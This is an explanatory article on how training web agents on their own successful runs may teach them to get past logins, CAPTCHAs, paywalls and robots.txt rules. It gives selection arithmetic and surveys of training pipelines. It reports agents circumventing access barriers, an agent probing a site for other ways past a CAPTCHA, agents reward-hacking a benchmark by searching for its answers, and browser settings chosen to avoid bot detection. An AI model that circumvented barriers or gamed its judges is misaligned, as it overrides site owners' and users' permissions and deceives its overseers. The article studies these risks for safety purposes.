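# How training agents on their own successes shapes their handling of logins, CAPTCHAs and other barriers

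## Self-training, access barriers and the ways an agent can respond

Self-training is a method of improving an AI model by training it on a selection of its own outputs. Developers of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, often let the model attempt many tasks and then train it on the attempts that succeeded. On the open web, some attempts run into a login, a CAPTCHA or a paywall. An agent that stops there has usually failed its task, so the attempt is left out of the training data, while an attempt that gets past the barrier and finishes the task is kept. Researchers have not established whether this teaches agents to get past barriers instead of stopping, asking or finding a permitted route. The evidence is indirect, because none of the closest studies trains an agent on its own successes at real CAPTCHAs or paywalls and then measures the change.

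### Agents, trajectories and judges

An agent works in a loop. The model reads an observation, such as the text of a web page, and writes an action. A program carries out the action and returns a new observation. *BrowserAgent* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives its web agent twelve actions: click, hover, type, press keys, scroll, open a tab, switch tabs, close a tab, go to an address, go back, go forward, and stop with an answer or "N/A". Such an agent handles a login page as it would any other page with fields to fill in, and the list doesn't mark which actions need somebody's permission.

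A trajectory is the step-by-step record of what an agent saw, thought and did in one attempt at a task. A success judge decides whether the trajectory completed the task. For coding tasks the judge is a program that runs tests on the agent's code, and for factual questions it can compare the answer with a stored one. Tasks on live websites often have no stored answer, so developers have a second language model judge the screenshots. Its verdicts can be badly wrong. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges with human labels. Two established judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge, passed at least 45% and 22% of the runs that humans had marked as failures. The judge that Rosset and colleagues built passed almost none.

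### The training loop and its relatives

In self-training, a developer has a model attempt tasks, keeps the attempts judged successful, and fine-tunes the model on them, which means training it further to produce the actions they contain. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) did one round of this with an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*. They ran the model ten times on each of about 7,200 programming tasks and fine-tuned it on the 6,548 attempts whose code passed the tests, roughly one in eleven. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software bugs, rose from 11% to 20%. A developer can then run the improved model on the tasks again and use its new successes for another round.

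A success filter keeps a trajectory only if the judge passed it. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning samples several attempts per task, discards those that fail the check and fine-tunes the model on the rest. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes this method as a standard way to train language-model agents.

During fine-tuning, the model learns from every action in a kept run, useful or not, unless the developers remove some, as Golubev and colleagues did with turns that had produced formatting errors. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) gives a small example of how unwanted behavior can pass a filter, using agents that tend to talk before the user has finished. Its filter rejected any run with more than 120 words of such talk. Most surviving runs were just under that limit, and training on them lowered the median only from 101 words to 97.

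Distillation uses the same loop, except that a student model learns from the outputs of another, usually stronger, teacher model. In *Marathoner* (2026), the Chinese model Kimi K3 was the teacher and attempted 53,000 tasks. The student trained on the 40,820 trajectories that passed every test. Those trajectories include whatever Kimi K3 tends to do on its way to passing, so a student can learn a way of handling barriers that it didn't have before. Many pipelines combine distillation with self-training. Yu and colleagues first trained their browser agent on 5,300 trajectories from GPT-4.1, then had it answer each question four times and trained it on correct answers it had produced.

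Online reinforcement learning drops the separate stage of collecting and filtering. The model makes attempts, receives a score for each, and the training program adjusts the model straight away. In their second phase Golubev and colleagues sampled ten trajectories per task and compared each score with the average of its group:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group

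(They add a tiny constant to the denominator, and a penalty for very long runs.) Training makes the actions in a trajectory more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If nine of ten runs stop at a barrier and score 0, and one gets past it and scores 1, the average is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3. The run that got past then receives an advantage of 3, and each of the nine that stopped receives about −0.33. A success filter would have discarded those nine runs, and the model would have learned nothing from them, but reinforcement learning makes their actions less likely. If all ten runs stop, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

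Despite that difference, the methods are closely related. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) classes filtered fine-tuning as a form of offline reinforcement learning, since keeping only the attempts with a reward of 1 is one way of optimizing for a reward. When only the outcome counts, self-training, distillation and online reinforcement learning all treat two trajectories alike if they reach the same result, however they got there.

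### What each barrier protects, and who can lift it

An access barrier is a login, CAPTCHA, paywall, permission check, robots.txt rule or rate limit that stops the agent from proceeding. A person or organisation puts each barrier in place to protect something. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to tell people from programs, and robots.txt is a file that lists the addresses on a site that automated visitors should leave alone.

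| Barrier | What it protects | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Login | An account and the data in it | The account holder, by signing in |
| CAPTCHA | The site, against automated traffic | The site operator; a human visitor can pass it in person |
| Paywall | The publisher's income | The publisher, or a reader who pays or has a subscription |
| Permission check | Files or functions reserved for certain accounts | The owner or an administrator |
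| robots.txt rule | Parts of a site that the operator wants crawlers to avoid | The site operator |
| Rate limit | The server's capacity | Usually time; otherwise the operator, with a higher quota |

The last column determines what a well-behaved agent can do next. At a login, it makes sense to ask the user. At a permission check, asking may not help. MDN's *403 Forbidden*, a reference page for web developers, explains that the server has understood the request and refused it, and that signing in again makes no difference. At a rate limit, the agent often only has to wait. The HTTP Working Group defines status code 429 as too many requests in a given time, and the response may state how long to wait.

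Unlike logins and CAPTCHAs, a robots.txt file cannot block an agent, which gets past it by ignoring it. Under the RFC Editor's *RFC 9309*, the standard for such files, crawlers "are requested to honor" the rules, which "are not a form of access authorization". It is also debatable whether an agent that opens a single page for a user is a crawler, and studies that count ignored robots.txt rules as violations assume that it is.

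When a link is dead or a server has crashed, nobody has refused the agent access, so it overrides no one's decision by looking for the page elsewhere. *AgentHeal* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agents at blocked pages, counts dead links and outages as barriers, which suits a test of whether an agent can recover the content from another source. When the question is permission, these faults have to be distinguished from refusals. The agent cannot always do this because, as MDN notes, a server owner may send "not found" instead of "forbidden" to hide that a resource exists.

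### Four responses to one paywall

Suppose a user sends an agent a link to a journal article and asks what share of the patients relapsed, but the article is behind a paywall.

The agent might look for a free copy, find none, and report that the article is behind a paywall and that it could not get the figure. This is a correct stop, which means that the agent ends a task it has no permitted way to finish and truthfully says what blocked it. In *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, a run earns no credit if it breaks off silently or if it performs the critical action while voicing doubts about it.

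The agent can also ask the user, who may have a subscription through a university, to sign in. This is a hand-over: the user does one step, and the agent can then continue the task. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, regard such a pause as part of competent work. The agent holds back its next action, states what is missing and takes a concrete step to get it, such as asking a question or handing over to the user.

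The article's authors may also have placed the accepted text in an open repository. Taking the figure from there is a permitted alternative, meaning that it meets the user's goal without breaking an access rule. An early preprint can contain a different figure from the published article, so an agent that relies on one should tell the user.

Circumvention is getting past the barrier without permission from the site, the user or whoever set it. Here the agent gets at the hidden text with no subscription and nobody's consent, and the user receives the same figure that the repository copy would have given. (An agent can also invent a figure, or take one from another article with a similar title. Those are false answers and belong under none of the four responses.)

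An ordinary success judge, which checks whether the user ended up with the right figure, scores the four like this:

| Response | What the user gets | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Correct stop | A truthful report, no figure | Failure |
| Hand-over | The figure, if the user signs in | Failure if nobody answers, otherwise success |
| Permitted alternative | The figure, from an open copy | Success, unless the task requires a particular site or the version differs |
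| Circumvention | The figure | Success |

The scoring rules of Rosset and colleagues support the first and third rows. An agent fails on outcome if it meets a CAPTCHA or login wall, reports it clearly and tries nothing else. An agent succeeds if it delivers a correct result from another source. Their judge also gives the blocked agent full marks on a separate process score, but a filter based only on outcome would discard that agent's run anyway. Their listed scenarios don't include an agent that gets past the blocker without permission.

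Whether an agent can pass by handing over to a human or using an alternative site depends heavily on the benchmark. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) lets a human step in at CAPTCHAs but fails any agent that finishes the task on a site other than the named one. The paper also found that three of eleven earlier evaluations counted CAPTCHA blocks as plain failures, while the other eight did not report how they handled them. In one run from *ClawBench* (2026), an agent asked to file a rental application met a CAPTCHA at every entrance to the required property site and moved to a different one. The judge failed it, citing the switch, though the agent had not submitted anything on the second site either. If a task names the site and no human is available, circumvention is the only one of the four responses that can still pass.

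Judges of this kind also don't distinguish between kinds of failure. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite the finding that graders of web agents give the same zero to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks the user's credit card. The finding comes from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025), which also used language models to help read the logs of agent runs. The logs showed agents searching for the benchmark online instead of solving the task. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a check without doing what the task was meant to require. It only partly overlaps with circumvention, because an agent that gets past a paywall may be doing exactly what the user asked.

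### Attitude as a measurable tendency

Here, an agent's attitude to barriers means how often it chooses each response to them across trajectories. It implies nothing about what the model feels or wants. Agents differ in their responses. In the tests reported in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), Anthropic's Claude, working in the Chrome browser, refused to solve one type of CAPTCHA in all 20 attempts. Another agent, Skyvern, responded to the same type of CAPTCHA by repeatedly reloading the page and looking for other ways in.

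An agent that refuses everything would score well if only refusals were counted, so AgentAbstain (Liu et al.) uses 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one version is fine to carry out and the other contains a single change that makes acting wrong. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it acts in the first case and abstains in the second. The best of 17 models got credit for 59.5% of the pairs, and skill at abstaining was largely independent of skill at solving tasks. This is some reason to doubt that training an agent to succeed at tasks also improves its ability to abstain.

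### Three hypotheses

The success filter may amplify circumvention. In a hypothetical set of 100 trajectories that meet a paywall, 60 end in a correct stop, 10 in a hand-over that nobody answers, 20 at an open copy and 10 in circumvention. The judge passes only the last two groups, because it checks whether the agent reached the figure, not how. Circumvention therefore rises from a tenth of the attempts to a third of the training set, and a model that copied the set perfectly would circumvent a third of the paywalls it met. Permitted alternatives grow by the same factor, from a fifth to two thirds.

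A milder hypothesis is that the filter leaves the training set without examples of agents stopping correctly, but does not amplify circumvention, which may be too rare or too seldom successful to appear in the set. The model then keeps its earlier tendency to stop or gradually loses it. If this hypothesis is right, correct stops will stay flat or decline, circumvention will not increase, and adding good examples of stopping should be enough to fix the problem. If the filter does amplify circumvention, developers also have to remove the runs that circumvented barriers.

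The third hypothesis is that the filter is neutral or even helpful, because runs that break rules fail more often. For example, an agent that spends all its steps fighting a CAPTCHA doesn't finish its task, so the filter discards the run. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) reports counts that support this hypothesis in one setting and weaken it in another. In a simulated airline help desk, only 10 of 189 successful runs contained a violation. The judge there compares the final state of the database with the correct one, so a forbidden change often fails the task as well. In AgentDojo, a test in which planted instructions try to lead agents astray, 71 of 570 successful runs contained a violation. In 26 of those 71, the rule checker had refused something the user had asked for. Excluding them leaves 45 runs, about 8% of the successes. A success filter keeps these runs, while a compliance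 filter would remove them because it also requires that no step broke a stated policy.

The actions Yu forbids are ones like paying a recipient the user never named, and none involves a paywall or a CAPTCHA. Each study of this kind also sets its own definition of "forbidden", so violation rates (the share of trajectories with at least one forbidden action) do not compare well across studies. Still, the contrast suggests that the third hypothesis should hold when the judge happens to check what the rule protects. Checking the airline's database would reveal a forbidden change, whereas checking the relapse figure from a paywalled article would not reveal how the agent obtained it.

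## STaR and expert iteration: what a filter for correct results selects

Whether a success filter amplifies circumvention depends largely on whether runs that circumvent a barrier pass the judge more often than runs that respond in other ways. This follows from the training loop, which researchers described in detail and used on a board game, school mathematics and translation before they applied it to web agents. Those earlier tasks have no logins or paywalls, so only the arithmetic of selection carries over to barriers.

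### From board games to language models

The loop goes back to expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, used to train a program for the board game Hex. The method pairs a fast player with a slow one. The fast player, the apprentice, is a neural network that picks a move without looking ahead. The slow player, the expert, is a tree search that runs 10,000 simulated games before it settles on a move. One round has four steps:

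1. The apprentice plays against itself, which produces a collection of board positions.
2. The expert works out its own move in each position.
3. The developers train a new apprentice to predict the expert's moves.
4. The new apprentice guides the expert's next searches, which makes the expert stronger too.

A search guided by one such network won 97% of its games against the same search without the network.

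In expert iteration, the apprentice learns the expert's choice in every sampled position, regardless of who won the game. The improvement comes from the search, which compares the available moves. In the better of two variants, the apprentice learned the share of simulations that went to each move, so it also learned from a close second choice. The language-model versions replaced the search with a pass-or-fail check on the final result.

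The best known of these is STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*. They started from GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and a set of questions with stored answers:

1. The model sees a question after a few worked examples and writes a rationale, meaning a chain of reasoning, followed by an answer.
2. If the answer matches the stored one, the program keeps the rationale.
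3. If it doesn't, the model gets the question again with the correct answer as a hint and writes a new rationale. Zelikman and colleagues call this step rationalization. If the new rationale ends in the correct answer, the program keeps it and removes the hint, as if the model had got there unaided.
4. The developers fine-tune the original model on everything kept.
5. The fine-tuned model attempts the questions again, and the loop repeats until its scores stop rising.

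On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy rose from 36.6% with prompting alone to 68.8% without the rationalization step and 72.5% with it. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy rose from 3.1% with prompting alone to 10.1% without rationalization and 10.7% with it.

*Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to translation, where quality is a matter of degree. In the "Grow" step, the model writes many translations of each sentence, and a second model scores them between 0 and 1. In the "Improve" step, the developers fine-tune the model on the translations that score above a threshold. They repeat this step with a rising threshold, up to 0.99 in the longest runs, each time continuing from the latest model. They keep human translations in the training data so that the model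 doesn't drift too far. On a German-to-English test, the average score out of 100 rose from 70.9 to 83.1 over two Grow steps.

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) describes ReST-EM, a simpler version for tasks whose answers can be checked as right or wrong. The model writes 32 solutions to each mathematics problem or 64 to each coding problem. The program keeps up to ten correct solutions per problem, and in each round the developers fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on them. "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a statistical method that alternates between estimating a distribution and fitting a model to it.

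### The selection rule

Singh and colleagues derive what the training set in such a loop should look like. An output's share of it is proportional to the probability that the current model produces that output, multiplied by the probability that the output counts as a success. To apply this to an agent at a barrier, one can add up all the runs that use the same strategy. If strategy j makes up a share pⱼ of the attempts at a task and passes the judge with probability sⱼ, then:

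share of j among the kept runs = pⱼ sⱼ / Σ pᵢ sᵢ

The sum runs over all strategies and equals the average pass rate on the task, so a strategy gains share in a given round exactly when it passes more often than average. Dividing the formula for strategy A by the formula for strategy B removes the sum:

odds of A to B among the kept runs = odds among the attempts × (pass rate of A / pass rate of B)

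A model that copies the kept runs perfectly starts the next round with the new odds, and the next filter multiplies them by the same factor again. If A passes twice as often as B, its odds against B double every round. In the formula, a strategy's share depends only on how common it is and how often it passes, not on whether it is permitted.

This reweighting is why filtered fine-tuning counts as a form of reinforcement learning. Zelikman and colleagues show that keeping only the correct rationales approximates a policy gradient, the standard update in reinforcement learning. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) builds on earlier work to describe filtered fine-tuning as maximizing a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective when rewards are sparse.

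### A login wall over three rounds

Take a task that leads to a login wall. At first the agent stops in 70% of its runs, which the judge never scores as a success. In 20% it takes a permitted alternative, and 30% of those runs pass. In the remaining 10% it circumvents the login, and 60% of those runs pass. (All these figures are invented.) If the model copies the kept runs perfectly each time, the three responses develop like this:

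| | Stop | Permitted alternative | Circumvention | All runs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 20% | 10% | 12% |
| After round one | 0% | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| After round two | 0% | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| After round three | 0% | 20% | 80% | 54% |

Stopping disappears after the first round and cannot return, because the formula only multiplies its share, which is now zero. Circumvention starts out half as common as the permitted alternative, is equally common after one round, and is four times as common after three. A developer would probably look at the last column, which jumps from 12% to 45% in the first round. The agent has become no better at either route, so the whole increase comes from its no longer stopping.

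If circumvention passes 15% of the time instead of 60%, perhaps because the site detects most attempts, the permitted alternative passes twice as often, so the odds shift toward it and circumvention eventually dies out. Circumvention's share first rises, however, from 10% to 20% after round one, before falling to 11% and 6% in the next two rounds. It rises because the filter removes the stops, which made up 70% of the initial runs, and circumvention's 15% pass rate is still above the 7.5% average for that round.

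The example therefore has two thresholds. If the pass rate is below 30%, the permitted alternative eventually displaces circumvention. Circumvention declines from the first round only if the pass rate is below about 6.7%. Between these thresholds, one round of filtered fine-tuning can make circumvention more common, even though many rounds would eliminate it. This matters because developers may run just one round, as Golubev and colleagues did with their programming agent.

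### Imperfect copying and ordinary tasks

Real fine-tuning doesn't reproduce the mix in the training set exactly. Suppose each round moves the model only halfway from its starting point to the kept mix, and circumvention again passes the filter 60% of the time. The result after three rounds depends on where each round starts. If the developers continue from the latest model, as in ReST, the agent circumvents in 59% of runs and stops in 9%. If they return to the original model each time, as in STaR and ReST-EM, it circumvents in 41% and stops in 35%, because each restart restores some of the original model's tendency to stop. Singh and colleagues restart to limit drift, and found that their coding models then did much better on a test they had not trained on. Restarting might also preserve some caution at barriers as a side effect.

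*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), a paper on stable reinforcement learning for language models, points out that a model trained without negative examples has an incentive to stay close to the distribution that produced its data, which limits its progress before it needs fresh samples. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained mathematics models with RAFT, a repeated form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. One model's average score on three tests rose from 23.6% to 52.3%, close to the 56.3% achieved with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method that also learns from failures. RAFT improved faster at the start, but the variety of the model's outputs soon collapsed and GRPO overtook it. The formula predicts such a loss of variety when one strategy crowds out the others, although Xiong and colleagues measured it in mathematical solutions,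 not in strategies for handling barriers.

Gains also tend to run out. On coding problems, Singh and colleagues saw most of the improvement in the first round, and further rounds made the model worse. So the 80% in the table is better read as a sign of the process's direction than as a forecast.

Most tasks also involve no barrier. Suppose 50 of 1,000 attempts meet the login wall and half of the other 950 pass. The filter then keeps 475 ordinary runs and only 6 from the login wall, 3 of them circumventions. The share of circumventions among the kept login-wall runs is the same as before, but a model may learn little from three examples, so its behaviour at the wall could change much less than the table suggests. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) describes more generally how accepted samples come disproportionately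 from easy prompts if every prompt gets the same number of attempts.

However, the 475 ordinary runs may also affect how the model handles barriers. All of them continue until the task is done, and a model could generalize that habit to situations where it should stop. The formula doesn't show whether this happens, because it treats each task separately.

### Tasks that drop out

A task on which every attempt fails contributes nothing to training. In reasoning research, this excludes many problems. STaR used only 69.7% of the CommonsenseQA training questions and 25.0% of the GSM8K problems without rationalization, and 86.7% and 28.7% with it. Singh and colleagues obtained at least one correct solution for about 5,000 of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, so their training set left out about a third of the problems.

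Developers have a good reason to discard tasks on which every attempt failed. Xiong and colleagues found that training on prompts with only wrong answers can harm a model considerably, and that most of GRPO's advantage over a simpler method comes from discarding them. In mathematics, a prompt that the model never solves is usually too hard. With agent tasks, the discarded prompts would also include tasks that the agent cannot complete without going beyond its permissions, where stopping correctly is the best possible result.

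Such a task is more likely to return to the training set when the model makes more attempts at it. Suppose the login wall has no permitted alternative, so only circumvention can pass, and 6% of attempts do (10% of runs circumvent the wall, and 60% of those pass). The filter then keeps at least one run from 6% of such tasks with one attempt per task, 22% with 4 attempts, and 86% with 32, the number Singh and colleagues used in mathematics. Every run it keeps is a circumvention. STaR would probably find even fewer, since its single attempt takes the model's most likely output, which here is to stop. More sampling adds solutions to difficult mathematics problems to the training set, and it would also add rare ways past a barrier. A cap of ten runs per task would give these circumventions even more weight, because it would remove runs from easy tasks but not from these.

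Some filters deliberately remove runs in which the agent gave up. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve at Web Agent Tasks*, Patel, Hofmarcher and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on its own runs in WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on simulated websites. They discarded any run in which the model wrote that the task was "impossible" or that it "cannot" make progress, along with runs that ended in "N/A", "No" or an empty answer and runs with technical errors. They did not use the stored answers to choose the runs, and about 43% of the 58 runs that remained had succeeded.

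In WebArena, stopping is sometimes correct. An agent that does nothing but stop and answer "N/A" solves 4.68% of the tasks, while the untrained model solved 7.14%. The filter accepted fewer than half of that model's successes, and the ones it missed probably include some correct stops. So a filter can reject every such stop even where the benchmark gives credit for stopping. Training still raised the success rate to 8.87%, though it fell to 8.37% after a second round.

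A training set of smooth successes may also lack examples of turning back. An agent that meets a login or CAPTCHA often needs to give up on that page and look elsewhere for a permitted alternative. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) studies backtracking in a mathematical model of a maze with several branches. It proves that a model trained only on the shortest correct paths does not learn to back out of a wrong branch efficiently, so its search time grows exponentially with the length of the branches. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own attempts, with a reward for reaching the goal and a penalty for longer attempts, does learn this, and its search time grows only in proportion to branch length. Another model can then learn the skill by training on the paths this model produces.

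The result covers a very simple model, and a filter for success alone keeps runs that went wrong and recovered. The result applies most directly to developers who also select the shortest or cleanest successes, since they would discard runs in which an agent met a barrier and found a permitted way around it.

### Risky moves that happened to work

So far each strategy has had a fixed pass rate. A single successful run, however, doesn't reveal whether the agent chose well or got lucky. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show the problem with a small gambling game. The player has three actions and at first picks each a third of the time. One is safe and always pays 1. The other two are gambles, and one of these pays 1 about half the time but loses so heavily otherwise that it averages −2.5. Among the runs that earned exactly 1, two thirds took the safe action and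 one third took that gamble. A model that imitates those runs gambles a third of the time and earns, on average:

(1/3 × −2.5) + (2/3 × 1) = −0.17

It could have earned 1 every time. More data doesn't help, because the losing gambles are missing from the set however large it grows.

Repeated self-training would correct this particular mistake. The safe action passes twice as often, so the gamble's share would fall from a third to a fifth and then to a ninth. Self-training fails to correct a risky action that passes more often than the safe one but does serious harm when it fails. In the login example, circumvention fails 40% of the time. Suppose a quarter of those failures get the user's account locked, and that a locked account is as bad as five completed tasks are good. Circumvention is then worth 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 per attempt, against 0.3 for the permitted alternative. Yet a success filter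 would still double the odds of circumvention each round, because it discards all failed attempts alike, whether or not they got the account locked.

Gulcehre and colleagues warn that a threshold filter can favour actions with highly variable results when the environment is partly random, but they set the matter aside because they treat translation as deterministic. An agent on the live web, by contrast, faces sites that change, detection systems that catch some attempts and miss others, and consequences that may appear only after the run has ended.

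One remedy is to judge a type of behaviour by its average result. Paster and colleagues group runs so that luck doesn't determine the grouping, and train the model on each group's average. In the gambling game, their method earned the full 1.0, while a standard model conditioned on each run's own result earned about zero. In *Don't lie to your friends*, Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues (2025) use a similar method to avoid training on lucky guesses when language models answer questions with search tools. They group the runs on each question by their sequence of actions, such as searching and then answering, and find the sequence with the highest average reward. If that average is high enough, they train on the best run that followed the sequence.

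Averaging removes luck, but it doesn't help when circumvention works reliably. In the login example, circumvention has the higher average pass rate, 60% against 30%. A rule that picks the sequence with the best average would select circumvention for every training run on that task, while the ordinary filter would select it for half. To change this, the developers would have to count the harm in the score or check for permission separately.

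### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Reasoning research has a well-documented case of a result filter keeping flawed runs. Each CommonsenseQA question has five options, so a model has about a 20% chance of guessing the right one, however poor its rationale. According to Zelikman and colleagues, simple tricks such as choosing the option closest in meaning to the question raise this to about 30%. They found rationales in STaR's output that led to the correct answer without supporting it. Some only made statements on the same topic, and others asserted that the question implied the answer.

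Two ways of getting more training data also produced more correct answers with faulty reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling more varied attempts substantially increased the number of such answers. On addition problems, the model's written working gradually became meaningless and the model stopped improving. Rationalization has a similar weakness, because a model that already has the answer can write reasoning to fit it. In preliminary experiments, Singh and colleagues found that rationalization substantially increased the number of correct answers with faulty reasoning, and they left it out of ReST-EM.

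Suppose half of a model's rationales are sound and lead to the right answer 90% of the time, while the other half are irrelevant and succeed only by chance. On questions with five options, the selection formula implies that irrelevant rationales make up 18% of the kept set after one round and 5% after two. On yes-or-no questions, where chance gives 50%, the figures are 36% and 24%. Consistent with this, Zelikman and colleagues report that tasks with a high chance of a correct guess yield many poor rationales, and they left filtering them out as an open problem.

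But the trend is downward in both cases. There is also a little direct evidence that the filter improves reasoning on average. Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 people to rank rationales for questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training. The raters were 30% more likely to rank the STaR rationale above the earlier one.

A judge that checks only results can also accept attempts in which the agent circumvented an access barrier, but repeated filtering may affect circumvention differently from flawed reasoning. Irrelevant reasoning passes by accident, and less often than sound reasoning, so repeated filtering tends to reduce it. Circumvention passes because it gets the agent to the content, and repeated filtering increases it if it succeeds more often than the permitted alternatives. The reduction in flawed reasoning is therefore reassuring about circumvention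 only where breaking the rule also makes success less likely.

Some reasoning researchers respond by checking the individual steps. *ReST-MCTS* (2024) trains a second model to score the steps of a solution and uses the scores to guide the search for training examples. In mathematics, a step that doesn't follow from the previous one is a mistake whatever the final answer. But a step that gets an agent past a login without permission may contain no technical mistake, and a model that had learned which steps tend to lead to success would score it highly. A step scorer can take the missing permission into account only if the developers supply the rule.

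## Web-agent data pipelines: what happens to runs that meet a login or CAPTCHA

The selection formula assumes that developers keep every run that passes the judge and discard the rest. Developers who collect training data on the web usually also choose tasks that avoid logins, tell the agent where to stop, and delete blocked runs under separate rules. These choices determine whether a run that got past a barrier reaches the training set. The evidence is mostly the rules themselves, because the papers report how well the trained models complete tasks, not what they do at a login or CAPTCHA.

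### Tasks chosen to avoid barriers

The simplest way to handle a barrier is to write tasks that don't lead to one. Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues (2025) did this with InSTA, the pipeline in *Towards Internet-Scale Training for Agents*. They took the top million sites in a public web archive, ranked by how prominently other sites link to them, and gave each address to Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B. The model either wrote one task for the site or answered "N/A". They instructed it to skip sites that require a login or account, and to write only tasks that change nothing on the web, such as looking up the price of a monitor. It rejected 85% of the sites, leaving about 150,000.

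The model received only the address of each site, which doesn't show where a CAPTCHA would appear. Its instructions also don't mention paywalls. The sample tasks include some for JSTOR and Springer, which charge for many of their full texts. Those tasks only require the agent to find a paper or identify the latest edition of a book, which it can often do without reading anything behind the paywall.

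*Explorer* (Pahuja, Lu and colleagues, 2025) revises the task during the run. Given a homepage, OpenAI's GPT-4o proposes a loose task and takes the first action. After each further action, it rewrites the task to fit what has happened so far. In one run, the task began as searching for the day's deals on Amazon and ended as proceeding to checkout with a particular discounted router. After the run, GPT-4o writes a single task description that covers all the actions, then judges whether the run accomplished it. Of 175,000 runs, 94,000 passed.

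Writing the task description after the run removes much of the pressure to get past a barrier, because the description can stop where the agent stopped. An agent given a fixed task in advance fails if it cannot log in.

In *Weblica*, Kar, Bachmann and colleagues at Apple (2026) moved the reinforcement learning entirely off the live web, because timeouts and bot detection make training there unstable. They built two kinds of practice site. For the first, a program records all the traffic of a browsing session on a real site and replays it offline. They kept 15,600 recorded sites and tasks, after checking that each task could still be solved in the replay. For the second, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code wrote small websites from scratch. Training used 2,560 of these, with 44,227 tasks in total.

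A replayed site has no live server behind it, so it cannot impose a new rate limit or bot check. The synthetic sites are meant to teach skills that include logging in, but Claude Code keeps revising each site until its tasks work, so a login there is presumably a step the agent is supposed to complete. An agent trained on these sites practises signing in, but it probably doesn't practise recognising a login it has no permission to pass.

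For contrast, Kar and colleagues cite WebGym, which trains agents by reinforcement learning on live websites and, they say, suffers from timeouts and bot detection. An agent trained live can meet real barriers during training, so its scores can directly shape how it responds to them.

### Runs that meet a barrier anyway

The InSTA agent, also based on Llama 3.1 70B, had ten actions to complete each task. The same model then judged the run from the list of actions and the final page, and returned a probability of success. Trabucco and colleagues applied three rules to choose the training runs:

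1. The judge had to be fully confident that the agent had succeeded and had been on the right track.
2. The run had to contain at least three actions.
3. The agent must not have met a server error, a CAPTCHA or any other block at any point.

The judge assigned full confidence of success to 16.7% of the tasks, or about 25,000 runs. Only 7,463 passed all three rules. The paper doesn't report how many runs each rule removed, so the number lost to CAPTCHAs is unknown.

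The third rule deletes runs in which the agent got past a CAPTCHA and finished its task, as well as runs that stopped at the CAPTCHA. The InSTA filter therefore favors neither circumvention nor stopping at visible blocks, which is evidence against the amplification hypothesis in this pipeline. It fits the milder hypothesis that the training set lacks correct stops, because the remaining runs contain no example of an agent that meets a CAPTCHA and either reports it or looks elsewhere for the same information.

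A rule about visible blocks cannot catch an agent that ignores robots.txt, because ignoring the file changes nothing on the page. Trabucco and colleagues recommend a standard like robots.txt for agents, which would let site owners set rate limits, close off certain pages or offer a practice copy of the site. They limited their own traffic to one task per site.

Pahuja and colleagues told their agents to stop at bot detection, CAPTCHAs, logins and payment requests, though the prompts printed in the paper give this rule only for logins and credit-card details. The judge rejects runs that end at a CAPTCHA or a bot-detection error. But, unusually for a success filter, it passes a run that ends at a login page if the task is a purchase and the agent has put the product in the cart or started the checkout.

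For tasks that ask for information, the Explorer judge also passes an agent that explicitly states the information is not available. It fails an agent that only repeats an error message it encounters. An agent that correctly stops at a paywall could therefore pass or fail depending on how it words its answer.

None of these rules deletes a run in which the agent ignored the instruction to halt, got past a CAPTCHA halfway through and then finished the task. The judge receives the actions and screenshots, but its instructions are to check whether the task is complete, not whether the agent had permission. Such runs are probably rare, because the agents were told to halt and Pahuja and colleagues monitored a subset of runs for compliance with the sites' access policies. They don't report how many such runs they found.

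### Screening, backtracking and browser settings

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the handling of blocks in more detail. The researchers collected runs by computer-use agents on websites, desktops and phones, and used them to test and train judges of whether a run succeeded, not to train agents. Many of the web tasks come from the InSTA pool.

During each web run, a program checks the first page and every later step for CAPTCHAs, bot checks, access-denied pages, login walls and rate limits. If a search engine blocks the agent, the program switches to another one. If the target site blocks the agent partway through, the program backtracks and tries another route, and it marks the run as blocked only when none remains. The program also limits how many agents visit a site at once and makes them wait between visits. The browser's settings are meant to make sites less likely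 to block it as automated.

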